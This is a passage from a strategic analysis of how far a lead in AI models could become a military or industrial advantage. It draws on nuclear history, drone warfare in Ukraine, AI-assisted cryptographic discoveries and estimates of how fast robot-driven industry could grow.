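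Stolen blueprints leave out some of the knowledge needed to build ships, aircraft and other complex machines, which helps leaders in those technologies keep their advantage. A leader in AI models has much less protection, because a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are the working product itself. A thief who copies them needs only suitable chips to run them, and does not have to rediscover how the developer made them. A follower may also use AI to recover some of what blueprints leave out, for example by simulating thousands of versions of a part, but it would still have to build engines and run them until they failed.

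Gady objected that a follower need not copy the leader at all. An anti-ship missile costs from a few hundred thousand dollars to a little over a million, while the American carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli accepted the point but noted that either side can force the other to spend heavily, as the American B-1 bomber did by making the Soviet Union invest in air defences. China was also building its own carriers, which he thought would be a strange choice if its leaders believed that missiles had made carriers useless.

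The interview's claims about drones have held up worst. Mauro Gilli said in 2019 that the excitement of the previous few years had faded because drones were vulnerable to simple countermeasures and needed communications networks that most countries lacked. Within a few years, small drones had become one of Ukraine's main means of defending itself against a much larger army. His argument probably still holds for the large, complex drones he had in mind. It did not hold for cheap ones, because makers can buy most of the parts and an army that loses hundreds can replace them.

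### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. Some American leaders talked as though this monopoly had already given them dominance. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly threatened to "pull an atomic bomb out of" his hip pocket if the Soviet foreign minister did not stop stalling.

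Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, calls America's atomic forces in these years a paper tiger. In early 1947 the country probably had parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. Strategic Air Command, the force that would have dropped them, was at half strength that year and had 22 bombers able to carry them. The bombs belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which guarded its secrets so closely that until the end of 1947 the officers planning an atomic war had little idea what the weapons could do.

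Early American plans for atomic war called for much more than the armed forces could carry out. Broiler, a plan from 1947, called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities and repeating the attack if necessary. Its planners assumed that at least 100 bombs would be available, but in June 1948 there were barely 50. The B-29 bomber could not reach some of the targets and return, so its crews would have had to fly one way. The planners also did not always know where the targets were. The Air Force had a list of about 4,000 industrial sites in the Soviet Union, but much of its information came from interviews with former enemy soldiers who had fought there.

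Politics slowed the buildup as much as engineering did. The armed services asked for $29 billion for the 1950 financial year, but President Truman would not go above $15 billion, partly because he feared that rearming would provoke a war. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for this money. The Navy's chief doubted that bombers could get through Soviet defences without fighter escorts.

In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed what the planned attack would achieve. Its report, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assumed that every bomb aimed at 70 urban areas over about thirty days would reach its target. On that assumption, the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, with the oil industry hit hardest.

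Even so, the committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. It thought bombing would make most Soviet people more willing to fight, and that the Red Army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East before shortages of fuel and equipment weakened it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff generally agreed, but regarded the psychological conclusions as informed opinion on a question nobody could answer firmly. The committee still considered the bomb a major part of Allied strength and the only way to do serious damage quickly.

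In this case the rival caught up in four years, before the leader had built a force that could reliably defeat it. This was partly because the leader did not try very hard. A government that wanted to exploit its monopoly could have spent more on bombers and given its planners better information, though it would still have had to wait for the reactors and plants that produced the explosive material. The example is therefore a better guide to a leader at peace whose voters want lower spending than to one that has decided to dominate.

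After the Soviet test, Moscow still had to go through the same slow work of producing bombs and aircraft, so the United States kept a large lead in usable weapons for years after it lost its monopoly. Most of the American buildup came in this later period. According to FAS's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, the stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. A country that loses its lead in a technology can still be well ahead in weapons if it started producing them earlier or produces them faster.

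A country leading in AI today would face a harder task in one respect than the United States did in 1945. The Soviet Union then had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but any rival that the United States or China might try to dominate with AI would already have them.

### AI on the battlefield

In 2018, Horowitz judged that no military had yet used AI in a way that changed how it fought. Project Maven and similar programmes were at an early stage, and developers of driverless tanks and underwater vehicles were struggling to turn prototypes into equipment that units could use.

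Ukraine has since put AI into the field on a large scale without the best models. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that its forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. These run on the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer with roughly a fourteenth of the power of a single H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. A model of this size can do a narrow task, such as recognising a vehicle in a camera image, but it cannot write a program or plan a campaign.

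Armies usually defend against drones by jamming the radio link between a drone and its operator. A drone carrying a small AI model that can recognise its target and steer towards it no longer needs the link for the last part of its flight, so jamming at that stage does not stop it. The defender then has to shoot the drone down, hide the target or confuse the drone's camera. Both sides can keep adapting, and because the model is small, the attacker can quickly retrain it and load it onto the next batch of drones.

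Gupta and Reddie also describe *Zhousidun*, a Chinese image collection for training a model to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. A missile that could aim at these parts might disable a ship without sinking it. The images are an early step towards such a weapon. Its makers would still have to fit the model into a missile, test it at sea against moving ships in bad weather, and produce enough missiles to get past a destroyer's defences.

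Both examples weaken the link between a lead in the best AI models and a military advantage. Gupta and Reddie argue that American export controls, which restrict the most powerful chips, leave systems of this kind almost untouched. A country that is months behind on the best models may be equal in target recognition, or ahead if it has more pictures of the right targets and more experience using them. The best models should matter more in designing the next generation of weapons and in tasks that require judgement over a wide range of material, such as planning an operation or combining intelligence reports.

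War also helps rivals catch up faster, because each use of a new system gives the enemy and its friends a chance to study it. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, conclude that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, and that AI tested in battle is already spreading. Electronic warfare began similarly, when Russian operators jammed Japanese radios in the first war fought with radio.

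Cheap weapons can spread even to groups without industry to support them. Kempkey and colleagues report that drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. The cartels gained skill in using drones, and AI played no known part in this. But a group that already flies drones would need only a small computer and a copied AI model to add target recognition.

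Small AI models have come into wide use in the war in Ukraine within a few years, much faster than radio spread through air forces. None of this measures how much AI has helped either army. Ukraine was also fighting for its survival, so it had strong reasons to ignore the habits that slow a peacetime military. The United States and China are not under that pressure now, but if war between them seemed likely, both might adopt AI much faster than their present programmes suggest.

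### Code-breaking and cyber operations

Code-breaking can turn a discovery into power with very little new equipment. During the First World War, British code-breakers read German diplomatic messages, including the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany proposed an alliance to Mexico. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war. This was one of the largest military effects of electrical communication, and it required a few clever people and access to a telegraph cable.

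In late 2026 AI began to produce discoveries that worried governments for the same reason. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* describes the first, from early November. RSA is widely used for encryption and digital signatures, and 1024 bits is an old key length that some systems still use. DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, found both weaknesses within weeks. One can be used to get around older protections on signatures, and the other concerns breaking keys in bulk.

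On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a newer family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal version of its model Claude found the results. As The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, so the work grows with the size of the problem much more slowly than the exponential rate that designers of such systems hope for.

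The official response took days. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the two main American standards, though they expect it to improve. NIST, which sets those standards, said on December 3 that it remained confident in them. The attack also needs a quantum computer, which is very hard to build. Both the panel's advice and the limits of the attack support continuing the move to the newer methods.

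A separate, unpublished set of discoveries about encryption now in use may matter more. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that these discoveries had led American officials to urge a faster switch to new encryption methods, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's summary of that report, the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it.

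The companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of December 5 that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They had already told the government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

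These events are the best evidence so far that a lead in AI can turn into an advantage very quickly. Such a discovery can be used without manufacturing anything. An intelligence agency that already intercepts a rival's messages could start reading them as soon as it had a working method and enough computing power, and it could also read messages it had stored for years. It is not publicly known whether any agency has done this with a method found by AI, and the published results alone would not let an agency read messages protected by the new standards.

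In this case the state also faced an obstacle that did not exist in the First World War, when the code-breakers worked for the British government. Private companies made the discoveries, and the state had to ask them for what it wanted. Their interests may differ from the NSA's, since a company with customers around the world has good reason to get a weakness repaired, while an agency that wants to read foreign messages may prefer to keep it secret. The agency would also have to protect American banks and government departments, which use much of the same encryption as everyone else.

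Fixing a weakness in an encryption method takes far longer than discovering it, because the fix means updating phones, servers, bank cards and military radios, and replacing some that can't be updated. A country that learns of the weakness first can start early and might be largely safe while its rival is still exposed. But if it moves too openly, it alerts the rival that something is wrong.

How long the advantage lasts depends mostly on how soon someone else makes the same discovery. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Downloadable Chinese models have recently lagged six or seven months behind in cybersecurity. If a rival took that long to repeat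 a discovery, the leader could read its messages until then. That could be very valuable in a crisis or a negotiation, and in a war it might be as useful as several divisions of troops.

An attacker can exploit a newly found flaw in a rival's software immediately, but each use risks revealing the flaw, which the victim can then repair. A lead in cyber operations therefore depends on finding new flaws faster than the other side repairs old ones. Better AI could help with both finding and repairing flaws, so the leader in AI gains most if it also protects its own systems first.

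### Ships, aircraft and munitions

Weapons that need factories and testing take far longer to field. The American F-35 fighter has more than 300,000 parts, by Horowitz's count, and changing one can require new tests of many others. Better AI might produce a good design in weeks, but the manufacturer would still have to order materials, make tools, build prototypes, fly them and train crews. A navy would wait even longer for a ship. If rivals can match the design software within months, the leader's advantage in such weapons will come mainly from its industry.

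Simpler weapons have sometimes arrived much sooner. Britain's aircraft output grew enormously in four years during the First World War, when an aeroplane was mostly wood and fabric with an engine, and a furniture maker could build part of one. By the late 1940s that was no longer possible. The P-51, a Second World War fighter, cost $54,000, and the F-89 that followed it cost $855,000, according to Battle.

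Small drones are cheap and quick to build, which makes them closer to the aeroplanes of 1914 than to the F-35. Horowitz suggested that AI might reverse the long trend towards fewer and better weapons, because software could coordinate large numbers of cheap machines to overwhelm an expensive one. Armed forces would then need less time to turn a new capability into a useful force. The number of machines a country can build would also matter more than the quality of its best model, provided that both sides' software is good enough. China would be better placed to build them in large numbers because it has a larger share of world manufacturing.

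How quickly a country can increase its output of munitions depends on the type. A cheap drone carries a small explosive charge that many workshops can fill, but a long-range missile needs a rocket or jet engine, a precise guidance system and specialised chemical plants. A country may be able to double its drone output in a year while its missile output hardly changes. In a war at sea between the United States and China, where targets would be hundreds of kilometres away, missile output might well matter more.

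## Estimates of how fast AI-run industry and robots could grow

A country's output of weapons depends on its industry, which in a rich country normally takes decades to double. Some researchers think AI and robots could cut that to about a year. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar explain how in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they wrote for the research organisation Forethought and describe as a rough research note. They expect an industrial explosion to have three stages: AI directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally very small machines do the building.

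Davidson and Hadshar expect this growth to start after AI has become very good at mental work, and to be slower than progress in AI itself. A developer can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but a company with a perfect robot design would need years to make millions of robots. Developers also have a huge store of documents to train AI on, whereas recordings of physical work are scarce and expensive to collect.

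### AI directing human workers

At first people would still do the physical work, and AI would tell them how to do it better. A worker might wear a camera and a microphone so that AI could follow the job and give advice on the spot. AI could also plan the work of a whole factory, or coordinate many people on a complicated project.

Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains to estimate how much AI could raise a country's output. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so AI might double output by bringing everyone up to their level. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better management might triple output. Office workers whose jobs AI had taken could move into manual work, which might double it again. The combined gain is 12-fold, which they round to about 10. In a summary of the argument, they say this could happen within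 a few years.

The tripling is the least convincing of the three, because the best firms often have better machines and locations as well as better managers. In American statistics, a plant near the top of its industry produces about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder's essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could improve, such as management. A third of 50 percent is about 17 percent, and replacing 3 with 1.17 lowers the total from 12 to a little under 5.

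Extra workers also need tools and materials. An aluminium smelter that already uses all the electricity it can get won't make ten times as much metal, however well AI directs its staff. The gains would probably be largest in construction and assembly, where people's skill and coordination matter most. A tenfold rise within a few years is also hard to reconcile with Binder's estimate that electricity generation would take about four years to double, even with robots doing the work.

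### Robots that build robots

Once people are working as well as they can, further growth requires robots. A large network of factories and machines would together make everything in it, including more robots, so no single robot would need to copy itself. The robot doubling time is how long a stock of robots and the industry behind it take to produce an equal stock.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that doubling the number of robots would take about a year with today's physical technology, if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

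Davidson and Hadshar derive the figure in two ways. One compares the value of what factories produce in a year with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022 American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had produced only buildings and equipment, they would have doubled their stock in about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four, and that running factories day and night would more than cover the cost of the robots' labour. That brings the estimate to a year or less.

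This calculation leaves out manufacturers' suppliers, which would also have to grow. The $2.6 trillion excludes the ore, electricity and other supplies that manufacturers buy, and the $5.4 trillion excludes the mines and power stations that provide them. If these suppliers take longer to reproduce themselves than factories do, industry as a whole will double more slowly than the ratio suggests.

The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume it would be twice as productive as the average worker, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. A robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

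But that price includes only a small part of the cost of a factory, because a manufacturer normally spreads the cost over many years of production. If it normally spreads the cost over ten years but the industry has to double in one, each robot's price has to cover ten times as much of the factory's cost. Faster construction also costs more. Davidson and Hadshar think these problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of about two years. In two years, a robot would earn $480,000, and it would cost at most $500,000 even if its whole price went toward factory space. They then suppose that half the price of a robot pays for engineers and managers whom AI would replace, which brings their estimate of the doubling time back to about a year.

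They put less weight on this second method, which depends on several round guesses. After discussing both methods, they conclude more loosely that early doublings would probably take on the order of a few years.

### A more detailed estimate

Binder replaces the single ratio with American government tables that record what each of 398 industries needs from the others. His method finds the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. For an economy with only one product, the growth rate *g* would be:

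*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *k*

Here, for each dollar of annual output, *a* is the value of the supplies used up, *d* is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and *k* is the value of the buildings and equipment needed. If *a* is 50 cents, *d* is 10 cents and *k* is 60 cents, each dollar of output leaves 40 cents to invest, and the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.67 a year, doubling in about a year. Binder solves the same problem for all the industries together, which also shows what mix of industries would grow fastest.

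The table gives his doubling times. Each row adds another obstacle to those above it.

| What the estimate includes | Round-the-clock staffing with normal stoppages | Every machine running every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
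| Part of output going to consumers | 26 months | 15 months |

Consumption affects growth the most, so a country's growth would depend heavily on how much its people or government chose to reinvest. The cost of robots matters little. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times the computing, the economy would double in about two years at today's working hours.

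These results are close to Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two estimates are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of factories' output with their value.

An economy would also take several years to reach the growth rates in the table. To reach the mix of industries that grows fastest, machinery would have to rise from about 1 percent of American output to 17 percent, and primary metals from 0.6 percent to almost 7 percent. Until then, a shortage of machine tools would hold back everything that needs them. Binder expects the second doubling of electricity generation to take about two years, half as long as the first.

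In a later part of the series, Binder argues that the economy could eventually double every four to eight months without any new technology. Firms wouldn't need offices, and they could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner and return to old methods that used more labour. A 1947 steel mill needed far more workers per ton than a modern one but less equipment, which would be worthwhile if robots made labour almost free. This estimate is less certain than his one-year estimate, because industries have changed so much since 1947 that many methods are hard to compare.

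Construction delays matter more when growth is fast. Binder shows this with the formula *g* = *r*e^(−*gT*), where *g* is the growth rate with delays, *r* is the growth rate without them, and *T* is the delay before new equipment starts work. By this formula, a six-month delay lengthens a doubling time of twelve months to about sixteen, and a doubling time of four months to about seven.

### Falling costs and smaller machines

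Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as producers gain experience. If a robot takes half as many resources to make, the same industry can make twice as many, so its growth rate doubles. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning that its percentage rate rises over time.

How quickly this happens depends on how many times production must double before costs halve. In the studies Davidson and Hadshar collected, halving costs took about three doublings for the American economy as a whole, two to ten in energy industries, and a fifth of a doubling for computer chips. They think robots would need one to five doublings.

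Suppose the number of robots doubles every year at first and their cost halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. Industry would then be 512 times its original size after five and a quarter years, compared with nine years if it kept doubling once a year. If costs halved only after every five doublings, the same growth would take seven years.

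These figures come mostly from industries in which output took years to double, and engineers used that time to find out what went wrong. If a factory doubles its output in two months, its operators can't yet know how its machines will wear over two years. AI might learn more than people do from the same experience, but some evidence takes time to appear, so costs may fall less with each doubling when output grows quickly.

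Growth in the last stage would come from making machines smaller. Small things can take in materials faster for their weight and are generally quicker to build, and small organisms tend to reproduce faster than large ones. In good conditions, a population of rats can double in about six weeks and a population of fruit flies in days. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the shortest doubling time for machines that could still build everything a modern economy makes is probably days or weeks. But animals produce only more animals, and nobody has built a tiny machine that can copy itself and also make turbines. Estimates of a doubling time of a month or less therefore depend on future inventions, while the one-year estimate depends only on AI that can run present-day machinery.

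### Materials, energy and land

Rapid growth would force mining companies to use poorer deposits. Binder estimates that over the first few doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment to produce the same amount, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. This would hardly slow the economy, because mining is only about 1 percent of economic output.

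Oil is a more serious problem, because building the factories and machines for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's remaining reserves. Binder finds that industry running entirely on electricity would double in about 18 months with solar panels and batteries, or 17 with nuclear power, compared with about 11 with fossil fuels.

These estimates treat the economy as closed, with every material it needs. But a country trying to grow quickly might have to buy copper, for example, from a rival or the rival's allies. A blockade or export ban could therefore slow its growth even if the world had plenty of copper.

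Davidson and Hadshar estimate how many robots the whole planet could support, starting from the 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach the Earth. Five percent of that could run 100 trillion humanoid robots if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. They estimate that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025, so the number could grow a billionfold. Their experience curves imply that the doubling time would fall to days or less before the number of robots reached that limit.

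Land would probably become a constraint sooner. Solar panels turn roughly a fifth of sunlight into electricity, so running that many robots would require panels over about a quarter of the Earth's surface, almost as much as all its land. The robots would need around 500 times as much energy as people use today, so energy use would have to double about nine times to reach that point. A contest between two countries might be over long before then. But a country would run short of land earlier than the global figure suggests if it had little to spare or its citizens objected to covering it with panels.

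### What robots can do now

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model for controlling robots, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as its most capable yet. According to a Chinese news report, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (Song, 2026), humanoid robots made by the American company Apptronik ran the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Germany and Hungary. The robots picked metal brackets out of mixed bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. After a few weeks of additional training, they succeeded 96 percent of the time.

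This was a proof of concept, and the companies did not say how many attempts it covered or how fast the robots worked. A 96 percent success rate is impressive for a humanoid but low for a car factory. If the rate applies to each part, a robot would fill a 20-part container without a mistake only 44 percent of the time. That may still be useful if one person can quickly correct the mistakes of many robots, but it is far from the fully automatic factory that the one-year estimates assume.

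Binder notes that general-purpose language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and that hobbyists have connected them to homemade robots. Other systems, trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers. Binder argues that AI able to do every job that can be done remotely could also operate machines, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require reasoning about space and predicting how physical objects behave.

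Binder also points out that the machines themselves have been good enough for decades. Industrial arms are stronger and more precise than human ones, and people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. If the main thing missing is control, better AI could suddenly make much existing machinery more useful.

### How quickly factories could make robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots the world makes and how fast that number is growing.

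| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid makers can double output every six months because their industry is tiny and can take parts, buildings and workers from much larger ones. The robot doubling time instead measures how fast all of those industries could reproduce themselves. Output of robotic arms, which do far more useful work than humanoids, is growing much more slowly.

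Robot prices have fallen quickly. Chinese manufacturers sell four-legged robots for about $1,600, over 90 percent less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges. Binder reports that Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500 and that Tesla aims to sell a full-size one for $20,000. His assumption of $30,000 for a mass-produced robot is therefore reasonable for the hardware, although no robot at that price can yet do a human worker's job.

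Reducers are the scarcest parts. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for strength, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and that a fairly simple humanoid needs six. If robot makers bought all of them, they could make 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times current production. A robot with very dexterous hands might need at least three times as many reducers. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* likewise finds that suppliers of many of the most expensive parts are at an early stage of large-scale production. But reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

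They expect a robot factory to take 6 to 9 months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. A Western firm could convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. They estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

Wartime production gives some idea of how much urgency can speed up industrial growth. American fighter aircraft production grew by a quarter each year before the Second World War and almost tripled each year during it. Synthetic rubber received a similar surge of government money, but the industry still took four years to build up from almost nothing.

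If useful robots created a surge in demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million robots each doing three shifts' work would equal 30 million workers, a quarter of China's manufacturing workforce. The estimate assumes that people run the factories, so it leaves out robots that build robots. It is a useful guide to the first few years, when there would be too few robots to affect construction much.

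A country with the best robot software might still depend on a rival for the machines. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported in July 2026 that the United States had moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, although many of the robots that could run Google's software come from China. Under such a ban, American firms would have to pay more for their first robots or wait for domestic factories.

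Chip plants, power stations and mines take longer to build than robot factories. Sytsma gives a range of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants, and a new mine can take more than a decade from discovery to production, though much of that time goes on exploration and permits. Long projects can overlap, so they slow growth less than their length suggests. By Binder's figures, the economy could double in roughly 17 months even if buildings took about four years to finish. But that estimate applies to an economy that is already growing steadily. In the first few years, industry would suddenly need plants that nobody had started building.

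A reader's comment on Binder's series suggests that doubling the supply of advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, although the reader thinks it is unlikely to prevent fairly fast growth. Binder allows extra time for starting up chip plants, because they have to raise the share of working chips gradually. How much the chip supply matters depends on how many chips a robot worker needs. Binder's central assumption is that one server can do the mental work of over a hundred people, but the estimate behind it is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. If robot workers needed a hundred times more computing than he assumes, a server would replace about one person, and the supply of chips would matter far more than the supply of reducers.

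Binder also assumes that AI would eliminate all the time spent on regulation, and he leaves out today's waiting lists for transformers and turbines. Both choices are reasonable for estimating what industry could physically do. In a forecast for a particular country, though, permits and waiting lists may account for much of the first few years.

### The case against explosive growth

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that such forecasts depend on the fragile assumption that doubling an economy's machines and robots at least doubles its output. If output rises by even slightly less, growth eventually slows.

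That is true in the long run but matters much less over a few doublings. If each doubling of machines and robots raised output by only 87 percent, the economy would have to expand its machinery a thousandfold before its growth rate fell by half. By then a contest between two countries would probably have been decided.

The Foundation also cites evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find, with American research productivity halving every 13 years. This is a good objection to forecasts in which growth speeds up because robots keep improving, but not to Binder's one-year estimate, which assumes no research.

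The Foundation also objects that somebody has to buy what the factories make. If owners spent everything on more factories, output would exceed demand and profits would collapse. Ordinary companies might well stop building for this reason. But a government that wanted military power could keep ordering factories and drones regardless of consumer demand, as governments did in the Second World War. The objection therefore applies more to a commercial boom than to a military buildup.

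Tamay Besiroglu, who has written about how AI could cause explosive growth, gave a different reason for caution in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that calling AI progress an "intelligence explosion" was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", because raw power grew enormously but many other changes mattered as much. He was criticizing the idea of AI rapidly improving itself, but the same could be true of robots. A country with a hundred times as many machines might also need new ports, safety rules and ways of settling land disputes.

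Some jobs may also resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This argument works if most people can learn the remaining task. If the task is adjusting the machines in a chip plant, dependence on a few thousand specialists might slow the rest of industry for years.

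Governments could also refuse to allow the buildout. Binder thinks they would struggle to keep refusing, because the factories could go almost anywhere and a country that allowed them would soon be far richer than its neighbours. Forethought's interview with him, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, also covers why competition makes restraint unstable. But a government whose voters oppose a mine or fear for their jobs may hold out for years despite that competition, and a delay that long could decide which country comes out ahead.

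Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, wrote that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. This criticism is fair. The calculations are persuasive evidence that materials and machinery would not by themselves prevent output from doubling every year or two, but they don't show when AI will be able to run a mine, a chip plant and a building site without people. The Mercedes-Benz trial suggests that AI is still far from being able to do so.

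### What a lead is worth

If two countries begin with equal industries, and the leader starts an industrial explosion a time *L* before its rival, the leader's industry will be larger by this factor, where *D* is the doubling time:

2^(*L*/*D*)

| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| 1 year | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 2 | 4 |
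| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

If output doubles every year, a six-month lead gives the leader 41 percent more industry than its rival, which is useful but well short of dominance. If output doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader's industry 64 times as large as its rival's. The American lead in AI models is now about three months, which would give the United States 6 to 19 percent more industry if output took one to three years to double.

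A rival that starts with more factories can cancel out the lead. If the rival's industry is *s* times as large as the leader's and output doubles every *D* years, the leader needs a head start of at least *D* × log₂(*s*) years to match it. If output doubles every year, that is one year against a rival twice as large and two years against a rival four times as large.

China's manufacturing output is about 1.76 times America's by value. The United States would need a head start of about ten months just to match it if its industry doubled every year. A three-month lead would be enough only if industry doubled in less than about four months, which is about as fast as Binder thinks present technology allows.

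The formula assumes that both countries' industries double at the same steady rate, that the rival's industry does not grow until its own explosion begins, and that neither country runs short of land or materials. It also assumes that the two industries are equally suitable for making robots and weapons. A country with many shipyards and machine-tool makers might have more useful industry than one would expect from its total output.

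The lead in the formula is a lead in starting the robot buildout, which may differ from the lead in AI models. A country that has the better model three months early but needs an extra year for permits starts the buildout nine months behind. Because the first doubling would probably be slow, an early lead would give a smaller advantage than the table shows. If the first doubling took four years, a six-month lead would give the leader only 9 percent more industry.

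Falling costs would have the opposite effect. If both countries' doubling times shrink as they gain experience, a small lead grows even if the rival stays the same number of months behind. A rival six months behind has 71 percent as much industry as the leader when the doubling time is one year, but less than 2 percent when it is one month. A follower that expected this would have a strong reason to catch up while growth was still slow.

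### Losing the AI race and winning the industrial one

Davidson and MacAskill asked whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI but win the industrial one, and discussed why such a state might have a structural advantage. They raised this as a possibility rather than a forecast.

An authoritarian government can hold down consumption and put more output into new factories. It can overrule objections to a power line or a mine and order workers to wear cameras so that AI can direct them. In Binder's example, two countries start at the same size, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first has about twice the output of the second.

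A follower whose industry grows faster can soon make up for a late start. Suppose the leader begins six months earlier and its industry doubles every twelve months, while the follower's doubles every nine. If both started at the same size, the follower would catch up two years after the leader began, when each had four times its original industry. A follower that started with more factories would catch up sooner.

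The follower would still need AI good enough to run its factories. It might have this within months if it could copy or download the leader's models, but much later if the leader kept its best systems private. The leader could also use better AI to design cheaper robots, and so grow faster than the follower despite reinvesting less.

It is also uncertain how well a government could direct such rapid growth. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether very capable AI would make prices less important for organising an economy. A listener replied that AI might learn how much steel a chair requires, but would find it much harder to learn what people want and how much they would pay for it. This difficulty matters less when a government is building power stations and robots, whose buyers are mostly other factories. Central planning might therefore work better early in a buildout than once the economy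 had to satisfy consumers.

In a November 2026 podcast for Forethought, Davidson and Avi Parrack discussed whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead in an industrial explosion. They expect SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. But rockets depend on launch sites and factories on Earth, which a rival could attack.

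## Growth models of a leading and a following country

The head-start formula assumed that both countries' industries grow at the same steady rate and left out what the follower gains by copying. Growth models, which are equations that relate an economy's present size and technology to its future growth, can include both copying and accelerating growth. Davidson used a simple one to ask whether a country leading in AI could outgrow all the others combined. Sytsma built a more detailed one for RAND, in which some forces widen a lead and others close it.

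### Why accelerating growth widens a lead

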